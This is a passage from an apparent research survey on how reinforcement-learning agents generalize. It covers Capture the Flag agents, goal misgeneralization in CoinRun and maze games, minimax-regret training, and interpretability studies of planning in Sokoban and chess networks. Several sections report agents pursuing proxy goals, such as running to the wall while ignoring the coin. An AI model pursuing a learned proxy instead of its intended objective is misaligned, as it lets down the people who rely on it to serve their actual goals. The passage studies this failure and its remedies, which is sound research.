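The fixed map was also unusually complex, so repetition was not the only difference between the two conditions. If the testers had studied a new map before each game, we could tell whether they needed to know the layout or to practise on it at length against these agents. A win rate averaged over random maps can also hide a few layouts on which the agents play badly. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues propose searching for such settings deliberately.

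### What the design added

Jaderberg and colleagues compared FTW with simpler agents to find out which parts of the method mattered. They also tested all the agents on fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent try to bring home as many flags as possible on new indoor maps 17 cells wide. The scores are averages over 10,000 matches.

| Agent | What it adds to the agent above it | Flags per match |
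|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points as reward | | 9 |
| Population training with Quake's points | 30 agents that train together | 14 |
| FTW with a single recurrent network | Evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW | Two recurrent networks at different speeds | 37 |

These agents all trained on ordinary Capture the Flag with the same kinds of maps, so map variety cannot explain the large differences between them.

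Evolved rewards added nine flags, and the two-speed design added another 14. Some of those 14 may come from the external memory, since the simpler agent is described only as using an ordinary recurrent network. The researchers observed that the full agents, unlike the simpler ones, had learned to coordinate as they moved through the maze.

The first step, from 9 to 14, is harder to interpret because the experiment changes several things at once. Unlike self-play, population training gives an agent varied teammates and opponents, which is a form of breadth. It also tunes the learning rate and other settings, and replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones.

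The fetch results also bear on the agents' goals, since the FTW agents evidently went for flags even with no opponents to beat. An aim of outscoring opponents gives no direction in fetch, but the full agents still collected 37 flags. Agents trained specifically on fetch, with a reward for picking up and capturing flags, collected 44, and the scripted bots collected 14.

NDTV quotes Wojciech Czarnecki, one of the researchers, as saying that changing the map forced the agents to find general solutions, because "they cannot just memorise a sequence of actions". That is plausible, but the 2018 study doesn't test it. The researchers ran one series of ablations on indoor maps and another on outdoor maps, and every ablation used the full range of maps of that style.

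### The missing experiment with maps

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ran that test in a simpler version of the game on a flat grid. They based the map generator on the one for Quake and used Quake's default points. Every agent had the same network and trained by self-play for 3 billion steps, but the number of training maps varied. The agents then competed on a map that all of them had trained on and on 100 new ones.

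| Training maps | Elo on the shared training map | Elo on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

On new maps, an agent trained on one map would score an average of about one point per 600 games against an agent trained on 10,000 maps.

Part of this gap is a difference in basic skill. The agents that had practised on a single map were the weakest even on that map. McKee and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to learn to find the flags on one large map where rewards are rare, whereas a varied set includes some easier maps. When the number of training maps rose from 100 to 10,000, the agents' rating fell by 121 points on the shared map and rose by 121 on new maps, so the added variety made them less specialised and better at generalising. On new maps, an agent trained on 10,000 maps would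 be expected to score about 67% against one trained on 100.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used one training map and varied how many agents trained together. The Elo rating rose from 751 for an agent training alone to 936 for two agents, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for 16. This supports the idea that varied co-players contributed to FTW's strength. However, these ratings come from the training map, so they aren't evidence that varied co-players help on new maps. In two of the other three games in the study, the number of agents made no clear difference.

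These results make Czarnecki's explanation much more credible. We can't infer from them how many maps the Quake agents needed, because those agents navigated from images of a three-dimensional world and had a different design.

### Varied maps or varied partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of breadth directly in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Some agents trained in one kitchen with a varied population of partners. Others trained only with copies of themselves, but in a series of kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. All agents trained for 3 billion steps.

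The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs in 100 new kitchens. Agents that had trained with many partners in one kitchen scored zero in all 100, because they had learned sequences of actions tied to that kitchen's layout, such as walking to a particular square and picking up whatever was there. Agents that had trained in many kitchens did far better, also with new partners. They even worked better with new partners in the five standard kitchens, which they had never seen and where the single-kitchen agents had trained.

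Surprisingly, training in varied kitchens prepares an agent for new partners. Jha and colleagues illustrate the reason with a game in which two players must each reach a different green square. If the squares never move, two copies of an agent can settle on a private convention, such as red goes up and blue goes down. Another pair may settle on the opposite, so when a player from one pair is matched with a player from the other, both will head for the same square. When the squares and starting points change every time, no fixed convention works, and the agents have to learn something more general.

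In a study with 80 people, agents trained in many kitchens scored higher than those trained with a population of partners. An agent trained in the test kitchen with a randomised partner scored higher still. But people rated the agents trained in many kitchens as better at adapting and less frustrating, and collided with them less often.

In Capture the Flag, agents cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team. Competition pushes self-play towards variety, since each side gains by finding what the other can't handle. Cooperation doesn't create this pressure, so the Overcooked results apply most directly to how FTW agents treat their teammates. Those results suggest that training on changing maps may have helped the agents play with unfamiliar teammates as well as navigate. However, FTW agents trained with varied teammates as well as varied maps, and the Quake experiments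 didn't separate the effects of the two.

### More maps and other kinds of map

The kind of map matters as well as the number. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to drive to a goal on four kinds of generated map, using the same network and number of steps for each kind. The table gives the percentage of successful drives on new maps of each kind.

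| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular passages | Tile-based layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Irregular passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tile-based layouts | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The robots trained on an endless supply of new maps with scattered obstacles were nearly perfect on other maps of that kind, but they crashed 97% of the time in mazes. A policy trained on all four kinds of map did about as well on each kind as a policy trained only on that kind.

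The FTW agents' success on new indoor maps is comparable to the 99.5% in the first row, and the larger maps are a modest step beyond it. DeepMind reports no test in which agents trained in the indoor mazes played outdoors, or the reverse. Jestel's results give some reason to expect that the agents would have done much worse in such a test.

Design also mattered for the robots. In a second experiment, all the policies trained on the four kinds of map together. Adding directions from a conventional route planner raised the success rate from 90.2% to 98.9%. A recurrent memory helped only the robots without these directions. In a trial with a real robot, the version with memory escaped a dead end that trapped the version without it. The planner uses a map of the surroundings, so it gives the policy information as well as a better method, much as AlphaZero's search uses the coded rules. FTW agents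 received no map and had to rely on memory, which may be why the two-speed design made such a difference in fetch.

By 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues had extended their methods to the full version of Quake III, which has extra gadgets, other team games and professionally designed maps. They reported that agents could play several maps and game types competitively, and were beginning to challenge the researchers in test matches. They gave no win rates and did not present this as a zero-shot test, so it shows that the training method worked on a richer game, not that the original agents could play it. DeepMind (2021) later broadened the training itself by using XLand, a world with billions of generated tasks.

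## CoinRun and maze agents that pursued the wrong goal

In Capture the Flag, no new map could distinguish going for flags from playing to win. In CoinRun and a maze game, researchers found agents whose aim differed from their training objective. These agents had trained on a huge variety of levels, but one feature was the same in all of them.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of how well agents play new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past still and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, which vary widely in difficulty.

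Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. For comparison, they also caused a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's images.

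The number of levels didn't help because the coin was next to the right-hand wall in all of them, so going right always earned the same reward as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues even list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent trained on too few situations tends to memorise sequences of actions and fail elsewhere.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels. Their agents failed in the same way, so the new design and a thousand times more levels were not enough to fix the problem.

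### An agent that ignores the coin still collects many

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

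Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward, so it had been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated for a policy that ignored it completely.

By definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the agent get low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low." It is unclear whether a 59% success rate qualifies, because it is poor for an agent that can reach the end of most levels but slightly better than the simple program's. The invisible-coin test avoids this problem by checking directly whether the agent responds to the coin.

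### Random coins in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the same kind of network, changing only how often the coin was placed randomly. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it and ran to the end roughly a third as often as before. Random placement in more levels reduced this failure further. More varied training therefore changed what the agents pursued.

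The effect is surprisingly large for so few levels. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 levels and can reach either the coin or the right-hand wall in any of them. If the coin is always at the wall, both goals lead to the same place in every level, and an agent that simply goes right collects the full 10,000 points.

If 2% of the levels have random coins, there are 20 such levels. Going right would still collect about 59% of these coins in passing, going by Armstrong and colleagues' figure. That leaves about 8 levels that tell the goals apart, and the policy loses about 80 points, or 0.8% of the total. (The true loss would be a little smaller, because some of the missed coins in their test were probably due to the agent dying or getting stuck.)

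A loss of 0.8% is small, but going for the coin loses no reward on the other 992 levels. The difference in reward during training therefore favours the coin over the wall.

Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position, placing it at random within the rightmost 20% of every training level. Their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, so training didn't have to cover every position. It only needed enough levels where running to the end and collecting the coin required different behavior.

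Chess self-play probably produces cases that distinguish winning from other goals without anyone designing them, because an opponent can exploit an agent that pursues any other goal. Nothing in a CoinRun level exploits the agent's mistake, so the designers have to create cases that distinguish the intended goal from others.

### The policy and the value estimate disagreed

The CoinRun agent had a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). Training used the critic to evaluate the actor's moves, but the actor chose them without using the critic.

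Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, whereas an agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back. Yet the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. In training the wall was solid and the coin stood beside it, so moving right led the agent to both.

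If a search like MuZero's relied on this critic, it would probably steer the agent to the wall and keep it there, replacing one wrong goal with another.

### Cheese in the corner

In the maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on generated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner.

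They tested how much variety would fix this by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner and increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer earned the full reward in training.

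The maze agent therefore needed more variety than the CoinRun agents. The cheese always stayed near the corner, which may have kept the proxy useful. But Shah and colleagues' coins also stayed near the end of the level, and their agents generalised well. How much variety an agent needs seems to depend on the game, and the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was no longer a clue. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since training had never separated colour from shape.

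*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reproduced this result with its first agent, in a simplified and much faster version of the game. The researchers then trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. The paper attributes the preference to agents detecting the goal through one of the image's colour channels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that used the green channel would detect a yellow gem but miss a pure red line, while one that used the red channel could detect both. The study found that the choice of channel is arbitrary and that retraining with a different random seed can change what an agent prefers.

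Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. The order of training also mattered. An agent that learned to pursue a red object before training on a red ring valued rings much less than it would have if the first object had been another colour. The agent could already find the reward by its colour, so it had little need to learn about the shape.

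Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how training for reward would change them. It also worked for types of training history that they had not used to fit it. The goals that agents learn in this simple setting are therefore at least partly predictable, although the seed can affect which goal an agent learns when training leaves more than one possible.

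### Too many keys

In the game of keys and chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited its reward. They then reversed the proportions.

With 10 keys and 5 chests, for example, 5 keys are useless. The trained agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

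Unlike the corner of the maze, the keys were necessary for getting the reward, but the agent learned to pursue them beyond the point where they were useful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it received a reward.

### Did the agents have a goal at all?

The CoinRun agent might have had no goal and merely followed a visual habit, such as heading for a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain its behaviour, but argue that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. They use "goal" for behaviour that looks directed at something. Shah and colleagues likewise count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants anything.

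The permeable wall is the best experimental evidence against the objection in its original form, because an agent that was simply attracted to the wall would not have run through it every time. But the same result makes the CoinRun agent's behavior look more like habit in another way, because "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" hardly requires a destination. The researchers' formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed does not settle this, because they applied it to constructed paths on a simple grid rather than to the CoinRun agent.

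The maze agent is a more convincing case. To reach the corner, the mouse often has to move away from it first, so always going up and right would leave it stuck. The mouse still reached the corner in new mazes, which takes at least some ability to choose different moves for the same end.

Better obstacle avoidance would have helped the CoinRun agent reach the end of more levels, but it would not have made the agent seek the coin. Changing where the coin appeared in training did make agents seek it. For the comparison with AlphaZero, this practical difference matters more than the terminology.

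### The limits of adding variety

The obvious remedy is to vary whatever stayed fixed in training. Shah and colleagues found that this worked in CoinRun, but warn that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before using an agent. The fixed feature in CoinRun is easy to spot once someone points it out, but in other games it can be something designers would hardly think of as part of the level.

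In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, for example, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the agent had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples.

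The fixed feature here was episode length. Agents trained for 100 steps experienced the game without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained for 200. The short-episode agent had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so its experience was enough to tell the two goals apart. But shields had been useful often enough that an agent that wrongly preferred them still scored well.

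Another agent pursued the wrong goal, although nobody had designed it to. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than a random player, even though it could see the penalties it was receiving. It had never trained with a partner that was reliably wrong, and its developers suggest using a wider range of partners to fix this.

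These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong goal despite a correct reward, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure. They propose varying each feature that stays fixed in a training environment and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. Nobody has reported such a count for chess or Capture the Flag.

### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

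Designers may not need to know which feature matters if the training program can find the revealing levels by itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this approach. For a policy π on a level L, the regret is

G(π, L) = max V(π′, L) − V(π, L)

V is the average return, meaning the total reward with later rewards discounted, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. If an agent runs past a coin worth 10 that it could have reached, its regret is about 10. On an impossible level, its regret is 0, so no training time is wasted on it.

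Ordinary training tries to maximise the average of V over the training levels. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels separate the proxy from the real goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that only comes within ε of the best possible average can therefore end with this agent if α is at most ε. In the CoinRun example the average loss was 0.8%, so training that stopped within 1% of the best score could have kept the policy of going right. Langosco and colleagues' results show that training does not always produce this outcome, although the theorem allows it.

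Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The guarantee follows in a few steps:

- A perfect policy that can see the whole level has a regret of 0 everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
- If training comes within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level.
- Its average regret is then at most ε on any mixture of those levels, however rare they were in training.

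The guarantee covers only levels the training program can produce, and it assumes the reward is correct on them. When the agent can't see the whole level, a modified bound applies.

The researchers tested practical versions of the idea in three grid games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish that is later moved elsewhere, and keys and chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One method stores levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains on those. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels to produce similar ones.

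When training levels were drawn at random, agents in the corner game and in keys and chests learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels separated the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The agents still scored well on ordinary levels and at pursuing the proxy, so their failures came from learning the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer separating levels, and all of them succeeded in the corner game at 1%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they could compute by solving each maze. It then avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 training levels separated the two goals.

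In most games nobody can compute the exact regret, so the alternative was to estimate it by subtracting the agent's current score on a level from its best score so far on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in keys and chests than drawing levels at random. When chests are rare, an agent seldom opens many of them by luck, so its best score stays low and the level seems to leave little room for improvement.

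The methods also did poorly when separating levels were very rare, because most of them had to find one before they could repeat it. When there were no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. KataGo's self-play similarly missed the positions its attackers later exploited.

### When no training level separates the goals

If designers can't produce a separating level before they use an agent, they need another source of information. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, looked for one in CoinRun with a proprietary method called ACE. Their agent first trained with the coin always at the right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and recorded the images it saw. ACE used these images to produce two guesses about the real reward. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to reaching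 the coin.

A person can choose between the two guesses by looking at one example image for each. The agent that pursued the chosen guess collected 71.70% of the coins after another 100,000 steps of training on the new kind of level, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, with no human choice, collected 65.42%.

The agent practised on levels with moved coins, so this was not a zero-shot test. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with real rewards on such levels, so it is hard to judge how close 71.70% is to the best possible score. But the agent's behaviour did change as they intended. In the level where the ordinary agent had kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

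## Sokoban and chess networks that plan without built-in search

The mouse in the maze experiments found its way to the corner of mazes it had never seen, without a built-in search. It may have learned to plan a route, or it may have learned habits that only look like planning. AlphaZero and MuZero certainly plan, because DeepMind wrote search into their programs. Researchers have looked for planning in agents without built-in search, mostly in chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They first tested the agents' behavior and later examined their networks.

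### Sokoban without a search

In Sokoban, the agent has to push every box in a small walled grid onto a target. It cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) used generated 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. The agent earned 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost a small amount with every step.

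Their agent, DRC, is model-free, so it has no built-in search and no separate model that predicts the effects of its moves. Its network is recurrent and keeps a grid of numbers in memory from one move to the next. It is also convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every square to combine the numbers stored there with those of the neighbouring squares. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move.

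Guez and colleagues compared this agent with other networks, including three whose structure imitates a planning method. The table gives the percentage of new levels each one solved.

| Network | Planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | None | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 25 | 92 |
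| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 21 | 84 |
| Recurrent network without a grid | None | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Repeatedly updates the value of each square | 12 | 56 |

All three networks with a planning structure did worse than the ordinary convolutional network, though I2A's developers had reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions. Design still mattered a great deal, but the helpful feature was a memory laid out like the board. The recurrent network without a grid solved only 74% of the levels.

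Conventional search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a nine-layer DRC agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Fewer levels, more boxes and time to think

Guez and colleagues also trained a large and a small DRC agent on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. The large agent was the standard version, and the small one had a single layer that ran once per move. With 10,000 training levels, the large agent's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while the small agent's was 33.5 points lower. The large agent also had about 300,000 more weights and did three times as much computation, so we can't tell whether its smaller gap came from running its layers repeatedly or from its extra size.

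Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. The researchers suggest that a larger set includes easier levels that help the agent get started, much as McKee and colleagues suggested for Capture the Flag maps.

The agents were trained on puzzles with four boxes. On puzzles with seven, the large agent's success rate fell by 3.5% and the small agent's by 18.5%. I2A's success rate had fallen by 34% in an earlier test of the same kind.

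A planner should also do better with more time to compute. To test this, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while their networks kept running. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, but a recurrent network without a grid did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found where this gain came from. With six extra steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed before and failed 2.2% that it had solved. In the levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it pushed a box to a spot where it blocked another box's path.

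The agent had also learned to give itself extra time. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They also trained agents that had the option to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving, and those agents replaced many of their circles with waiting.

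An agent with only fixed reactions to the picture on the screen would gain nothing from waiting. But this evidence is only behavioural, and Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

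### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues looked for plans with a probe, a very simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For each square, the probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or that the agent would never do so. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and then checking what it had done.

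In each layer, the DRC agent stores 32 numbers for every square. Call this list g. For each answer k, the probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and computes the score

ℓₖ = wₖ · g

The probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to work out a solution by itself. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the level instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

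When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the agent kept computing. In one level, the network first represented a short route that a box could not follow, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The probe's predictions became more accurate as the agent got extra computing time. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probe could decode its plans well.

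Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar probe on much harder levels. It predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To find out whether the agent relied on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the stored numbers for a few squares:

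g′ = g + wₖ

Adding wₖ, the probe's weights for answer k, to the activations it reads raises its score for that answer by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive. The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route, and the weights for the direction that followed the long route at that route's start.

After this change to the third layer, the agent walked the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. When the change targeted a box's route instead of the agent's, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Changes to the first layer were less reliable for boxes, succeeding in 56.2% of cases compared with 31.5% for random changes.

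These levels were simple and hand-made. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make a box go in a chosen direction only 49.3% of the time. Many failures were attempts to send the box in a direction that would have left it stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end.

When the researchers imposed a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it also usually formed a better plan and followed it. This fits Rohin Shah's idea of goal-directed behaviour, since the best way to predict what the agent will do after the disturbance is to work out what would solve the level from there.

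### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning process from the network's weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is the set of values that one of those numbers takes across the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels represent planned movements. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two.

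The network constructs a route in several overlapping steps:

- It activates these channels next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends each piece of route by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
- If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

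The weights that extend a route contain part of a model of the game, because they encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in a given direction. The network learned this model through training on reward, and the same mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

To check their account, they erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

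In 2024, the same research group had tentatively concluded that the agent did not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. It had found no representation of each plan's value. The 2025 study did find that the network represents competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The activations do not record a route's length, but the network tends to pick the route that first connects the box to a target, which is usually the shortest because routes grow at a limited speed. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

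A convolutional network without memory can also plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to decode future box pushes from their ResNet about as accurately as from their DRC agent, which has memory. But the ResNet had to work out its plan from scratch at every step and could not improve it by waiting. It solved 59% of the medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC agent.

### Plans on unfamiliar levels

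Bush and colleagues also tested their agent on levels with extra boxes, levels where walls appeared or vanished during play, and even levels without the agent in them. The probes still revealed sensible plans, but these were individual examples, with no measured success rate.

The original agent could not play on larger boards because its last stage accepts only one board size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes and tested the agent on puzzles collected from the internet. It solved 221 of the 486 puzzles that fit on a 10×10 board (45%), but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions (13%). Larger puzzles are often harder for any player, so the unfamiliar board size may explain only part of the drop.

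In a simpler test, the agent had to push boxes along a zigzag corridor. It solved levels up to 15 squares by 15 but failed at every larger size, no matter how long it computed. In those larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route. In 2025, the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the agent then solved a level of 40 squares by 40. Its method of building routes worked on the larger board, but with the original weights, long routes faded before they were complete.

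These are capability failures, as is a rare mistake in which the agent pushed a box onto a target, removed it, put another box there, and repeated this indefinitely while a second target stayed empty.

### What the plans are for

The Sokoban results show an agent's goal more clearly than a record of wins does. The network builds its routes backwards from the targets in its input, so a target in a new place produces a new route. In contrast, the CoinRun agent's value estimates did not depend on whether the coin was present.

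Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They note that its internal preferences differ slightly from the training objective. Training penalised the agent for every step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't depend on length. It finds short routes as a side effect of how it extends them. This difference is harmless in ordinary levels.

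A planner like MuZero could still pursue the wrong goal, however, and head for the wrong corner. The generator placed Sokoban's targets all over the board, so the targets were not tied to any one location during training. The Sokoban studies did not test agents trained with the targets always in one place. Taufeeque and colleagues hope their agent will help others learn to identify a network's goal from its internals.

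### Looking ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. Without search, the network is rated over 2,600 on Lichess.

The network is a transformer, a design also used for language models. It stores a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in each of its 15 layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another.

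Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, even though the rook does not move there until White's next turn.

The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's processing of the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the player's second move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, had an average effect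 of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues blocked only that connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log-odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Other heads carry information between squares that a particular piece could move between. Blocking what these heads carried away from the later square, such as what a rook could attack from h4, had an effect of at least 1.5 on the log-odds in 60% of the longer puzzles.

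A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The probe weakly detected information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two about equally good solutions. Disturbing the square of a later move in one solution often made the network more likely to begin the other, so the network appears to consider more than one line.

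This version of Leela learned to plan by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, not from reward alone, so it may have learned to look ahead because the earlier version did. The Sokoban agents had no searches to imitate, so they are better evidence that reward can produce planning.

The best-known example of strong chess without search is a transformer described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained it to approximate the judgements of a strong search-based engine, and it reached grandmaster strength, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Jenner and colleagues consider the Leela network similar in design and at least as strong, and suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer may have learned to look ahead too.

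### Winning moves that the network discards

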